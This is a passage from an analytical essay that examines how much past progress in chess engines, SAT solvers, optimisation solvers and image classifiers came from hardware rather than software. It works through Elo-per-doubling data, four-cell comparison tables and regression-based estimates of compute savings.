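The rating therefore rises by the same $bT$ points with every doubling of compute, so it grows with the logarithm of compute. If it grew with the square of compute, one doubling would quadruple an engine's rating from 2,850 to 11,400. A square law would also have no fixed meaning, because the zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary. Hippke later correctly described the relationship as "log-linear" in a comment under *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*.

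When the line is straight, the ratio of the two players' expected scores does follow a power of compute. This ratio is $10^{d/400}$, where $d$ is the difference in their ratings. If an engine gains $g$ points per doubling of compute and plays a copy of itself with $k$ times the compute, the copy's expected score is $k^{g/120}$ times the engine's. At 70 points per doubling, the exponent is about 0.6. An exponent of 2 would require about 240 points per doubling, which engines gain only when they have very little compute.

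### The value of a doubling changes

Many estimates use 70 Elo points per doubling throughout, as if the curve were straight. Laskos, in *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, tested this with the engine Houdini 3 by playing it against a copy of itself that searched twice as many nodes:

| Thousand nodes per move | Gain in Elo | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 303 | 16% |
| 4 to 8 | 280 | 18% |
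| 8 to 16 | 237 | 23% |
| 16 to 32 | 208 | 27% |
| 32 to 64 | 179 | 33% |
| 64 to 128 | 156 | 38% |
| 128 to 256 | 136 | 43% |
| 256 to 512 | 134 | 47% |
| 512 to 1,024 | 115 | 51% |
| 1,024 to 2,048 | 93 | 57% |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 79 | 61% |
| 4,096 to 8,192 | 78 | 64% |
| 8,192 to 16,384 | 68 | 67% |

The first six matches had about 5,000 games each, the next three about 2,000, and the rest about 1,000. Even the last gain has a standard error of only about 6 points. Laskos's rule of thumb is that doubling $N$ nodes gains $18{,}100/(\ln N)^2$ points, which is 313 at 2,000 nodes and 95 at a million.

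The rule doesn't work for Stockfish 8. It predicts a gain of 71 points from that engine's last doubling in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, but the actual gain was only 14. Hippke called 70 points per doubling "forum wisdom" and concluded that the value depends on the engine. Another participant wondered whether Stockfish was better optimised for small amounts of hardware.

The figure of 14 points is imprecise because it comes from only 100 games. If four fifths of those games were draws, its standard error was about 16 points. The top four doublings together are stronger evidence. They add up to 97 points, an average of 24 per doubling, and the standard error of that average is about 8. The true value near the top is therefore very probably well below 70.

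Komodo 9.3 is a better-measured example of the same decline, with 3,000 games per match. According to *Doubling of time control*, eight successive doublings, starting from games of roughly ten seconds, gained 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51 points. The decline may have gone much further since then. Blass (2026), in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most*, claimed that a doubling used to gain about 70 points and now gains the top engines almost nothing. When a curve is that flat, a small error in a rating causes a large error in the horizontal reading.

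The choice of slope can change which engine looks stronger. In the forum thread *WCCC 2016 Live games*, one member estimated how strong the engine Jonny would be on hardware 20 times as fast. He added 300 points to its rating of 2,963, which put it 30 points above Komodo. A factor of 20 is 4.32 doublings, so he assumed about 70 points per doubling. Another member used 42 points per doubling, a value meant for such high speeds, and got a gain of only 181 points, which would leave Jonny about 90 points below Komodo. Laskos thought the gain might be even smaller.

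### A constant lead and a growing saving

Flattening curves also affect the comparison between Christiano's two matches. Suppose a new engine is 200 Elo points stronger than Houdini 3 at every node count, and both use the same computation per node. At 8,000 nodes, Houdini would gain 237 points from a doubling, so it would need 200/237, or 0.84, of a doubling to match the new engine. The compute-saving factor is $2^{0.84}$, or 1.8.

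At 1,024,000 nodes, the next two doublings give Houdini only 93 + 79 = 172 points. It still needs 28 of the 78 points from the doubling after that, or 0.36 of a doubling. The total is 2.36 doublings, a factor of 5.1. The same calculation at other node counts gives:

| New engine's nodes per move | Houdini's nodes for equal strength | Compute-saving factor |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 14,000 | 1.8 |
| 64,000 | 160,000 | 2.5 |
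| 256,000 | 760,000 | 3.0 |
| 1,024,000 | 5,300,000 | 5.1 |

Christiano's first match starts from the old engine's compute instead of the new one's. If Houdini has 8,000 nodes, the new engine needs to make up 200 of the 280 points between 4,000 and 8,000 nodes, so the factor is 1.6. The second match, with the new engine at about a million nodes, gives 5.1.

A larger second ratio is not enough to prove that an engine was adapted to bigger computers. The new engine has the same lead over Houdini on a small computer as on a large one. Its compute-saving factor grows because Houdini gains less and less from each doubling, not because anyone tuned the new engine for large searches. Dividing 5.1 by 1.6 would therefore wrongly credit adaptation with a factor of about three.

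A constant factor can be just as misleading when the rating lead shrinks. If the new engine needed a quarter of the nodes at every level, the factor would always be 4, but its lead at equal nodes would shrink from 445 points at 8,000 nodes to 172 at a million. Someone looking only at the ratings might conclude that the new engine performs badly in long searches. Laskos's own table shows this pattern. Giving Houdini twice the nodes is always a factor of 2, but the resulting lead falls from 303 points to 68.

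A lead that grows with compute is stronger evidence of adaptation, because flattening alone would not produce it if the compute saving stayed constant. For example, the advantage of Stockfish 13's neural network at equal nodes rises from nothing at a few hundred nodes to about 100 points at 64 million. But this doesn't show that the developers would have made different choices on smaller machines. Showing that would require a modern engine tuned for small machines, as Christiano suggested.

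### A model with two logarithms

When Christiano shared the graphs that gave the 50-fold saving at the 1995 level, a commenter eyeballed a simple formula from them. It treats the rating as the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, plus a steady gain from software:

$$E = \ln(\ln C) + t$$

The commenter left out all constants and assumed that compute grows as $C = e^t$. Then $\ln C = t$, so $E = \ln t + t$, and the rate of progress is

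$$\frac{dE}{dt} = \frac{1}{t} + 1$$

The first term is progress from hardware and the second is progress from software. They are equal at $t = 1$. Hardware contributes more before that time, and software contributes more afterwards, even though compute keeps growing exponentially.

To date the change, one has to restore the constants. With $E = a\ln(\ln C) + bt$ and $C = e^{ht}$, the rate is $a/t + b$, and the two terms are equal at $t = a/b$. The commenter didn't estimate $a$ or $b$. The date also depends on the unit of compute, because the model sets $t = 0$ when $C = 1$. Switching from nodes to thousands of nodes changes the shape of a curve with two logarithms, whereas it only shifts a curve with one logarithm by a fixed number of points.

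The model assumes that software improves by the same number of Elo points every year at every amount of compute. As in the example with Houdini, the compute-saving factor then has to grow. For two engines built $\Delta t$ years apart, equal ratings require

$$C_{\text{old}} = C_{\text{new}}^{\,k}, \qquad k = e^{b\,\Delta t/a}$$

and the factor is $C_{\text{new}}^{\,k-1}$. If $k$ is 1.1 and compute is in nodes, the factor is 2.5 at 8,000 nodes and 4.0 at a million. The formula can therefore reproduce a larger saving at the 2015 level than at the 1995 level, but it can't test whether adaptation was the cause, because it includes none.

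The double logarithm also flattens too slowly for Houdini. If a doubling at 2,000 nodes adds 303 points, the double logarithm predicts that a doubling at 8 million nodes adds about 148, but Laskos measured 68. The commenter was rightly cautious about the exercise and expected other problems to scale differently.

### Years on the horizontal axis

Reading compute from a graph with years on the horizontal axis requires another conversion. In his 2021 graph, Hippke matched the year 2022 by hand to 100 million nodes per second, and said it could move by a year. A reader had asked why the curve for Stockfish 8 did not meet the most recent engines at the top. This is partly because Stockfish 8 dates from 2016, while the curve places its fastest hardware in 2022.

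The error of up to two years that Hippke allowed for in his 2020 graph is not very serious. His typical speeds for 2000 and 2021 imply a doubling every 2.3 years, so two years is a factor of about 1.8. Converting a long gap into compute is riskier, because hardware did not improve at a constant rate. In his posts, he equates a gap of about ten years with two to three orders of magnitude. Ten years is a factor of only 19 at the average pace since 2000, but Stockfish's speed rose 125-fold between the 75 MHz Pentium of 1995 and his baseline, an Athlon 64 from about ten years later.

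### Ratings from different lists

Combining rating lists can create a similar error on the vertical axis. The yearly ratings in Hippke's graph come from the Swedish association's list, which has a sudden jump in 2008. The jump is probably only partly an artifact of that list, though Hippke called it one and said that similar lists don't have it. AI Impacts quotes an analysis by Katja Grace, who found that the association had introduced faster test computers just as the engine Deep Rybka 3 overtook its predecessor. Two other lists that had not changed their hardware also show large jumps around then, so some of the improvement was real.

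The average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points at that time, which Grace found was roughly how much the list's jump exceeded those on the other lists. If each doubling of compute adds 70 points, attributing those 120 points to better software would overstate the saving by a factor of 3.3.

The same caution applies to old engines that are still on a list. The list Hippke used changed test machines over time, from a 90 MHz Pentium to an i7-4770K, and he found no case of an old engine being tested on a modern machine. The rating gap between an engine from 1997 and one from 2021 therefore partly reflects the difference between their computers.

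A wrong starting rating can distort a comparison more than a change of machine. Hippke added Laskos's Houdini results to his graph of Stockfish 8, but he had no rating for Houdini at a known node count. He guessed a rating of about 3,200 for the top of the series, at 4.1 million nodes per move. With that guess, Houdini needs 3.1 million nodes per move to reach 3,170, while Stockfish 8 needs 0.87 million, or 3.6 times fewer.

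Laskos, however, placed Houdini's rating of 3,170 at 131 million nodes, 16 doublings above 2,000, which changes the factor to 150. Neither factor is reliable, because Houdini's rating comes from a list with 40 minutes for 40 moves, while Stockfish's starting point comes from games with 15 minutes for 40 moves. All the engines on a list get the same amount of time, so their ratings relative to each other need not rise when everyone gets more. Placing the two curves correctly would require games between Houdini and Stockfish at known node counts.

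### Flattening in a few games

People have drawn conclusions from the shape of these curves since the early 1980s, sometimes from very few games. Ken Thompson tested Belle, then the world computer chess champion, by playing copies of it against each other at different search depths. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) describes his first two experiments. The first covered depths from 3 to 8 half-moves, with 20 games per match. Each extra half-move gained 246 points on average, with no sign of diminishing returns. The second, which Thompson published with Joe Condon in 1983, covered depths from 4 to 9 and played every version against every other, again with 20 games per match. The average gain was 217 points per extra half-move, and the ratings curve seemed to flatten slightly from depth 6 onwards.

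Thompson could compare these numbers with Monty Newborn's suggestion that doubling a program's speed adds 100 points. If an extra half-move multiplies the number of positions by 5.5, it requires $\log_2 5.5$, or 2.46, doublings and should add about 250 points. Condon and Thompson found that the ratings in their wider range grew more slowly than that.

Twenty games per match are too few to show that the gain from an extra level of depth shrinks as depth increases. In the first experiment, the version at depth 3 scored 4 points out of 20 against the version at depth 4, a gap of 241 Elo. The version at depth 4 scored 5.5 against the version at depth 5, a gap of 168 Elo. The 95% intervals run from about 90 to 640 Elo for the first gap and from 20 to 430 for the second, so the true gain could have risen. Heinz reanalysed seven published experiments of this kind, from 1982 to 1997, and found that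 none had enough games to measure the differences with confidence. He estimated that each match needed at least 1,000 games.

He then ran such an experiment with Fritz 6, using 1,050 to 3,000 games per match. The gain from searching one extra half-move was 159 Elo points at depth 5 and 169 at depth 6, then fell steadily to 84 at depth 11. Heinz was 95% confident that the advantage was smaller at the greater depths. The deeper-searching version lost about 11% of its games at almost every depth, but its wins fell from 56% to 36% as draws became more common. So the flattening is real for Fritz, at least in Elo, although the Belle matches were too short to establish it.

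Heinz's results still can't be plotted directly against compute, because they give the gain per half-move of search depth. Fritz prunes some branches and extends others, so the compute needed to search another half-move can vary with depth. Converting the gains into Elo per doubling of compute would also require the number of nodes searched at each depth.

The choice of axis can also make a curve look flat. If an engine gained exactly 70 points from every doubling of compute, its curve would be straight on a logarithmic axis but level off on an ordinary one. A commenter under Hippke's 2021 post suspected that chess programmers had made this mistake with Belle. Houdini's gains in Laskos's data shrink from one doubling to the next, so its curve bends even on a logarithmic axis.

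### Extending the curve

Christiano's second match often requires a longer curve than anyone has measured. Several formulas may fit the measured part well and differ enormously beyond it. Laskos fitted this one to the gains from the first 12 doublings:

$$\text{gain from the } n\text{th doubling} = \frac{323.4}{0.0602\,n^{1.592} + 1}$$

For Houdini to gain 1,000 points from the level Laskos put at 131 million nodes, this formula requires about 70 more doublings, while his rule of thumb requires about 62. The two amounts of compute differ by a factor of more than 100, even though both formulas come from the same person and the same matches. The model with two logarithms, adjusted to give the same 50 points for the next doubling, would require only about 29 doublings.

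Laskos also added up all future gains to estimate the rating of a perfect engine. He first got 4,877, then 4,870 after another doubling and 4,810 after one more. Another forum member added up the gains from the rule of thumb and got 4,593 or 4,541, depending on where the sum began. Laskos discussed a ceiling of only 3,700 to 3,800, based on Komodo, in *Doubling of time control* in 2017. Three years later, another member pointed out that Stockfish 12 was already rated about 3,700 in fast games on eight processors, though it was losing fewer than 1% of them.

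Laskos then withdrew his general claims about the gain from a doubling and the rating of a perfect engine. He wrote that both depend on the openings, the opponents and how the rating formula treats draws. An engine that is very good at tricking imperfect opponents might have no upper limit on its rating against them. A complete 32-piece endgame table would never make a losing move from a drawn position, but it might still have a lower rating than many imperfect engines because it would not favor moves that trick opponents.

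## Dividing past progress between hardware and software

Forecasters often want a percentage, such as the share of twenty years of progress that came from better software, rather than a compute-saving factor. The percentage requires more measurements than the factor, and it may have no single correct value even when every measurement is exact.

### The four-cell table

To divide progress, an experimenter runs the old and the new program on both the old and the new machine. With invented chess ratings, the four results might be:

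| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old engine | 2,400 | 2,800 |
| New engine | 2,700 | 3,000 |

Total progress is 600 points, but software's share of it depends on whether you count software or hardware first, and the table gives no reason to prefer either order. If you count software first, the new engine adds 300 points on the old machine and the new machine adds the other 300, so software's share is 50%. If you count hardware first, the new machine adds 400 points to the old engine and the new engine adds the other 200, so software's share is 33%.

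The two orders give different results because the changes interact. Separately they add 300 and 400 points, but together they add only 600, so the change counted second is credited with 100 points fewer than it would add alone. Interactions like this are likely in chess, where gains from extra compute shrink as engines get stronger. An interaction can also be positive, if the new program makes good use of a machine that the old one can't use well, and then the change counted second is credited with more than it would add alone.

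The same reasoning applies to ratios of running times. Suppose the new program is 50 times as fast as the old one on every machine, and the new machine runs every program 20 times as fast as the old machine. The total speedup is a factor of 1,000, and software accounts for log 50 / log 1,000, or 57%, of the doublings in speed, whichever upgrade comes first.

One compromise is to average the two orders, which economists call the Shapley value. In the chess example, software gets 250 points, or 42%. The averages have a convenient property:

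$$\text{software gain} - \text{hardware gain} = P(\text{new program, old machine}) - P(\text{old program, new machine})$$

Here the difference is 2,700 − 2,800 = −100. The two mixed cells are therefore enough to show which change contributed more on average, but calculating a percentage requires all four cells.

### Old and new SAT solvers

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tested old and new solvers on both old and new computers, using a standard computer science problem called SAT. SAT, short for satisfiability, asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. They presented the experiment as a contest between new solvers on a 1999 computer and old solvers on a 2019 computer.

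The old computer had a 467 MHz Pentium III, and the new one had Xeon processors running at 3 GHz. On both, each solver had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory per problem. Out of 200 problems, they solved:

| Solver | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege_v3 (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| **Average of the old solvers** | 53 | 80 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
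| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| **Average of the new solvers** | 94 | 191 |
| Solved by at least one old solver | 87 | 124 |
| Solved by at least one new solver | 124 | 198 |

On average, new solvers on the new machine solve 138 more problems than old solvers on the old machine. Software contributes 41 of these, or 30%, if you count it first, by switching solvers on the old machine, and 111, or 80%, if you count it second, by switching them on the new one. The difference of 70 problems, about half of the total, is the interaction between hardware and software. These are problems that an average old solver couldn't finish on the new machine and an average new solver couldn't finish on the old one.

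Averaging the two orders gives software 55%. If a problem counts as solved when any solver on the team solves it, the teams tie at 124 problems and the average is 50%. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware. That is a fair reading of the mixed cells, but it doesn't mean that better algorithms or better hardware alone would have produced half the progress.

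The tie also gives a rough estimate of how much compute the new solvers save. In 900 seconds, new solvers on the old machine achieved what old solvers did on the new one, so the saving at that level of performance equals the ratio of the machines' speeds. The paper doesn't measure this ratio, but a similar pair of processors in a later study of optimisation software differed in speed by a factor of about 20.

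The choice of problems and solvers affected the table. The new solvers solved nearly all the problems on the new machine, so a harder set would probably have shown a larger interaction. But Fichte and colleagues rejected many recent competition problems because they were too big for the old machine. They also left out most solvers from before the late 1990s, because the best of those they tested solved fewer than 20 problems even on modern hardware.

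Those early solvers used a method called DPLL, which tries a value for one variable, follows the consequences, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. All six solvers in the contest also learn from each contradiction by adding a new rule to the formula, so that they don't repeat the mistake. The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote solvers of both kinds in a uniform style, without tricks for particular hardware. His basic DPLL solver solved 6 problems on the old machine and 4 on the new one, while his learning solver solved 31 and 98. Changing both the solver and the machine therefore added 92 problems, and hardware's share depends on which change is counted first. The new machine accounts for a loss of 2 problems if it is counted before the new solver, but a gain of 67 if it is counted after.

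MapleSat19 won the 2019 SAT Race, but on the old machine it solved 29 fewer problems than Glucose. The 2019 version of another solver, Lingeling, solved 70 problems there, while its 2013 version solved 87. Fichte and colleagues have no firm explanation but suspect that tuning for modern hardware contributed. If so, that tuning is the kind of adaptation to bigger computers that Christiano wanted to separate from other software progress in chess.

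### Bixby's benchmark

Optimisation software has an even longer record. In a linear program, the goal is to find the quantities that minimise a cost or maximise a profit under linear constraints. In a mixed-integer program, some of the quantities must be whole numbers, for example because a company can't open half a factory. Mixed-integer solvers search a tree of possibilities and discard branches that cannot contain the best answer.

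*A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) describes a test of twelve versions of the commercial solver CPLEX, from 1991 to 2007. Bixby ran each version on 1,892 real-world mixed-integer problems, using identical machines and a limit of 30,000 seconds per problem. He then compared each version with the next on the problems that at least one of the two had solved, counting a timeout as 30,000 seconds. He took the geometric mean of the solve-time ratios for each pair of consecutive versions and multiplied these means together, which gave a total speed-up of more than 29,000 times.

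Separate tests of Gurobi, a solver whose first version was roughly as fast as the last of those CPLEX versions, showed a further 16.2-fold speedup by 2012. Multiplying the CPLEX and Gurobi speedups gives a total of about 470,000, or 18.8 doublings in 21 years, one every 13 months. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a total of 780,000 for 1991 to 2015.

One CPLEX release in 1998 accounts for a tenfold software gain. According to Bixby, researchers had spent about thirty years developing ideas that commercial solvers ignored, and the CPLEX team set out to include as many as possible at once. A software gain can therefore come decades after the discovery behind it.

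Hernandez and Brown point out that the time limit makes the early solvers look better than they were, so the estimate should be conservative. Suppose three successive versions are each ten times as fast as the one before. An easy problem takes them 1,000, 100 and 10 seconds, and a hard one would take 1,000,000, 100,000 and 10,000. The true gain from first to last is 100. With a limit of 30,000 seconds, neither of the first two versions solves the hard problem, so only the easy one counts and the measured gain between them is 10. Between the second and third versions, the easy problem gives a gain of 10, but the hard one gives only 3, because the second version is counted as taking 30,000 seconds. The geometric mean is 5.5, and multiplying the two gains gives 55. Comparing the first and last versions directly gives ratios of 100 and 3, with a geometric mean of only 17. Hernandez and Brown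 also note that Bixby ran the company that sells Gurobi and had an incentive to show large gains.

But multiplying the steps can also overstate progress, because each step uses a different set of problems. Suppose the first improvement cuts the easy problem from 10,000 seconds to 100 and doesn't help with the hard one, which takes just over 30,000. The second improvement cuts the hard problem to 300 seconds and doesn't help with the easy one. The first step gives 100, since it leaves out the hard problem, and the second gives 10. Their product is 1,000, although each problem is only 100 times faster than at the start.

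A direct comparison suggests that the measured speed-up depends heavily on the method. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by Lodi of the same first and last CPLEX versions, with the same limit of 30,000 seconds. Lodi's study probably uses Bixby's own data, since it and an earlier account of Bixby's test both give a total of 1,852 problems. The direct speed-up was 67.9 rather than 29,000, which would mean that speed doubled every 32 months rather than every 13.

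The direct figure is certainly too low. On one type of machine, the first version solved 15.0% of the problems and the last one 67.1%, so for about half of the problems the old solver's true time is unknown and the time limit is used instead. The true factor for a fixed set of problems could be far above 68, but finding out how far would mean running the 1991 version for months or years. The 13-month doubling time is therefore better read as an estimate for problems that were just becoming solvable at each step than as the speed-up on any fixed set.

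All of these tests hold the hardware fixed, so they fill only one column of the four-cell table. But Bixby gives a hardware factor for linear programs. From 1988 to 2004, algorithms became 3,300 times as fast and machines 1,600 times. That is 11.7 doublings from software and 10.6 from hardware, so software contributed 52% of the total. These figures don't support as strong a claim as the one *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* quotes. Expert advisers to the US president wrote in 2010 that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors.

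### Solvers from 2001 to 2020

Koch and colleagues compared solvers from around 2001 with those of 2020. They found that hardware had become about 20 times as fast, while software had improved by a factor of about 9 for linear programs and 50 for mixed-integer ones. Multiplying the hardware and software factors gives total speedups of about 180 for linear programs and 1,000 for mixed-integer ones. Software accounts for 42% of the doublings in speed for linear programs and 57% for mixed-integer ones.

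For each problem, they took the fastest solver available in each period. This matters because no single solver was best on every problem. On an earlier problem collection, the three main commercial solvers had about the same average speed but differed by factors of up to 1,000 on individual problems.

Koch and colleagues' table has no result for new solvers on old computers, because current solvers won't run on those 32-bit machines. They therefore measured the hardware gain with old code and the software gain on the new machine. The new solvers could also use eight processor cores, while the old ones mostly used one, so part of the gain from the extra cores counts as software. The same new algorithms would probably have gained less on a 2001 machine with a single core and little memory.

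The hardware factor is also too uncertain to reduce to a single number. To isolate it, the team ran 16 network problems on a part of CPLEX that had barely changed in twenty years. The new machine was about 20 times as fast as an 870 MHz Pentium III when it was running nothing else, but only about 10 times as fast when its other cores were busy. On 33 linear programs solved with a different algorithm, the speedup averaged 21 times and ranged from 16 to nearly 47.

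Problems that the old solvers could not finish are harder to include. If the new solver takes one second and the old one never finishes, the speed-up is 7,200 with a two-hour limit and 86,400 with a one-day limit. Koch and colleagues point out that by adding such problems and raising the limit, a researcher could produce any factor at all. They therefore report these problems separately. There were 149 that no old solver finished within 24 hours. (In slides on the study, Koch and colleagues give 156 out of 240 and call it 62%, but 62% of 240 is 149.)

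The average of 50 therefore leaves out most of the benchmark set, including the problems on which software progress was probably greatest. Gains also vary widely between individual problems. One problem took 54 seconds with an old solver on the old computer and 1.62 seconds with a new solver on the new computer, a combined gain of 33. Another fell from more than 32 hours to 2.67 seconds, a gain of almost 44,000, because the new solver no longer had to search a tree of 28,354 nodes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the combined gain since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude, a range that seems more informative than any average.

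Koch and colleagues describe a typical sequence. A problem almost always first becomes solvable because of a better algorithm. Hardware and software then both make it faster to solve until it counts as easy, and after that nearly all further gains come from hardware. The software share is therefore higher for a benchmark of problems that only recently became solvable than for one of easy problems, even with the same solvers and machines.

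### Estimates without all four cells

Most fields don't have old programs that still run, so researchers have tried to infer the shares due to hardware and software from historical records. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) subtracted an estimate of hardware's contribution from the total improvement and credited software with the rest. She found that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and that the evidence was consistent with hardware causing about half of the gain.

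The remainder depends on how many points a doubling of speed is worth, and Grace calls the estimates very noisy. One of her comparisons implies 0 to 30 points, while forum members usually said 60. An older estimate of 200 points for a sixfold increase in speed works out at 77 per doubling. If speed doubles every two years, these values give hardware very different shares of the 50 points a year:

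| Elo per doubling of speed | Elo per year from hardware | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7.5 | 15% |
| 60 | 30 | 60% |
| 77 | 39 | 77% |

Grace compared engines on equivalent hardware to check that software had contributed something. A 2006 version of the engine Rybka was rated about 200 points below a later version, so hardware can't account for all the progress. But the comparison can't show software's share over forty years, particularly since nearly all the progress after 2006 seemed to come in one jump.

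Grace concluded that, across the fields she studied, gains from algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Software's share of total progress was therefore 33 to 50%, which is easy to confuse with the first range. Software accounts for one third of the total if it adds half as much as hardware, and one half if it adds the same amount.

The evidence behind this range is uneven. For physics simulations, she relied on examples from a report that argued for more funding for them, and she could not tell how much of the progress in factoring large numbers was due to hardware. Her SAT data are better, because the competitions in 2007, 2009 and 2011 ran solvers on fixed hardware. Overall, solving times fell by about 5 to 15% a year, but they fell much more for hard problems. By one of her measures, types of random problem that had taken over 100 seconds took on average 12% as long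 two years later, while those that had taken less than a second took longer. Some of this contrast may be luck, since a problem that took unusually long in one competition will tend to take less time in the next.

Grace treated the survey as a first look. She suggested obtaining old programs and running them on modern machines to separate the contributions of hardware and software. This would supply the missing measurements of old software on new hardware.

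*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reached a very different result for chess. Among programs from 1957 to 2019, computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings. The paper attributes the other 12% to factors such as algorithmic improvement independent of computing power. Across chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, the share it attributes to computing power ranges from 49% to 94%.

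But computing power can explain the variation in ratings without having caused all of the progress. In their chess data, a tenfold increase in computing power goes with a gain of 242 Elo points, and computing power grew by 38% a year, or tenfold about every 7.1 years. If a tenfold increase were really worth only 120 points and better software added 17 points every year, ratings would rise by 120 + 17 × 7.1, or about 241 points, over those 7.1 years. Someone who fitted a line to ratings and computing power alone would get a very good fit and credit the whole gain to computing power, although half of it came from software.

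Software and hardware improved over the same decades, so the historical trend can't separate their effects. Comparing programs from the same year on very different computers would help, as would running old programs on new machines. Thompson and colleagues argue that the relationship between computing power and ratings is causal, and more computing power certainly improves play. But they also cite Hippke's estimate that a modern engine could have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 PC. If that is even roughly right, software alone added hundreds of Elo points, and the 12% understates its contribution. Their figure is better read as a measure of how closely ratings and computing power rose together.

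### Hippke's shares for chess

Hippke compared Stockfish 3 with Stockfish 13 and concluded that compute explains 30 to 50% of progress in computer chess and algorithms explain the rest. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times the compute, roughly the hardware gain from 2013 to 2021, raised its rating by 189 points. He divided this by the 379-point gap between the two versions on the CCRL rating list to get 50%, and by the 631-point gap in Stockfish's own tests to get 30%.

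This calculation is correct only if the gap already includes the hardware gain. It probably doesn't. CCRL's list runs on an i7-4770K, the same processor that Hippke chose to represent 2013, and Grace describes CCRL's conditions as equivalent hardware and time. The 379 points would then be the software gain on the old machine, and the hardware gain comes on top:

| | 2013 processor | 2021 processor |
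|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 3 | 0 | 189 |
| Stockfish 13 | 379 | not measured |

If the gains are additive, the missing cell is 568 and hardware's share is 189/568, or 33%. With the 631-point gap, hardware's share would be 189/820, or 23%. Hippke used the same 189 points with both gaps, but self-play inflates one of the gaps, so the 189 points can match the scale of only one of them.

The gains from hardware and software may not be additive, because newer engines tend to gain less from extra compute. In the self-play matches by rebel13.nl, Stockfish 14 gained only 88 points when its time rose from one second per move to eight. If Stockfish 13 gained the same from the new processor, the missing cell would be 467. Hardware would then account for 40% of the progress if counted first and 19% if counted second, an average of 30%.

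The split can also be measured in compute, which avoids the Elo scale. Hardware improved by a factor of 8, or three doublings, while software progress from Stockfish 3 to Stockfish 13 cut the compute needed by a factor of about 32, or five doublings. Hardware therefore accounts for three of the eight doublings, or 38%. This agrees reasonably well with the shares above, and about a third seems a sensible estimate of hardware's share over these eight years.

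Before running this experiment, Hippke had estimated a split of 70% software and 30% compute. He reasoned that in about eight years Stockfish had gained 700 points on constant hardware, while compute had grown 400-fold, worth 375 points at 70 per doubling. But a factor of 400 is 8.6 doublings, or 605 points, which would make the split 54% software and 46% compute. The 375 points correspond to a factor of about 40, so 400 is probably a typo for 40. A factor of 40 in eight years also matches a common version of Moore's law, one doubling every 18 months.

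If hardware became 40 times faster, software accounts for 65% of the progress and hardware for 35%, which he rounded to 70% and 30%. He later measured a hardware speedup of only 8 times, which would be worth 210 Elo points and raise software's share to 77%. But the 700 points credited to software appear to come from matches between versions of Stockfish, which exaggerate software's contribution. Replacing them with the CCRL gap of 379 points lowers software's share to 64%.

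Hippke offered his 70 to 30 split as a likely result for the previous 25 years, although his figures cover only eight. Christiano's comparison with 1995 covers the longer period and gives different results. At 1995 playing strength, software cut the compute needed by a factor of about 50, while hardware improved by a factor of well over 1,000, so software supplied at most 36% of the doublings. At modern strength, the software saving is much larger, with a crude estimate of 11,000 for Rebel 6 against Stockfish 13. With the same hardware factor of 1,000, software would supply 57% of the doublings.

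## Estimating savings in training compute from published models

To learn how well a neural network design from 2015 would perform with far more compute, researchers would have to train it again, which at a modern scale could cost as much as training a modern model. Most estimates of algorithmic progress in AI therefore rely on models that developers have already trained. For each model, researchers collect its performance, training compute and release date, then fit an equation that predicts performance from compute and date.

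### Converting a year into compute

In its simplest form, the equation is

$$P = k \ln F + g\,t + a$$

where $P$ is performance, $F$ is training compute, $t$ is the release date in years and $a$ is a constant. The coefficient $g$ is the gain from one year of better methods at constant compute. As with a rating gap in chess, the value of extra compute, here $k$, converts this gain into a saving:

$$\text{compute-saving factor per year} = e^{g/k}$$

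Suppose ten times the compute adds 5 points to a score and each year of progress adds 2. A year of progress then raises the score as much as multiplying compute by $10^{2/5}$, or about 2.5. Researchers define a model's effective compute as its actual compute multiplied by the saving accumulated since a reference date. In this example, a model trained two years after that date has effective compute 6.3 times its actual compute, so the methods of the reference date would need 6.3 times as much compute to match its score.

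This approach gives one rate for all levels of performance. Hernandez and Brown had used a single level, the accuracy of AlexNet, and found that the compute needed to reach it halved every 16 months. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated that the pace estimated from a single level could vary by a factor of about ten, depending on whether the level was easy or hard. A regression in effect averages over the levels, as *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) explains, but it needs a lot of data and assumes that scaling curves have a particular shape.

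### Image classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu used more than a hundred published image classifiers, all tested on a standard collection of photographs called ImageNet. They included at most three models from any paper and left out later re-implementations of old models, which may benefit from newer software libraries. Their equation treats accuracy as a product of two terms, so that a shortage of either compute or training images holds a model back:

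$$P = \sigma(C) \times \sigma(D), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

$C$ depends on the date and the logarithm of compute, and $D$ depends on the date and the logarithm of the number of images. Each year adds 0.159 to $C$, and each unit of log compute adds 0.154. The compute needed to reach a given $C$ therefore falls by a factor of $e^{0.159/0.154}$, or about 2.8, each year, which halves it about every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu report a halving time of nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. This corresponds to a yearly factor of about 2.5, with an interval from 1.4 to 8.

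The date had no clear effect on how well models used their images. Its coefficient in $D$ was 0.019, with an interval that includes zero. Most of the measured progress therefore came from better use of compute rather than data.

### Language models and the factor of 22,000

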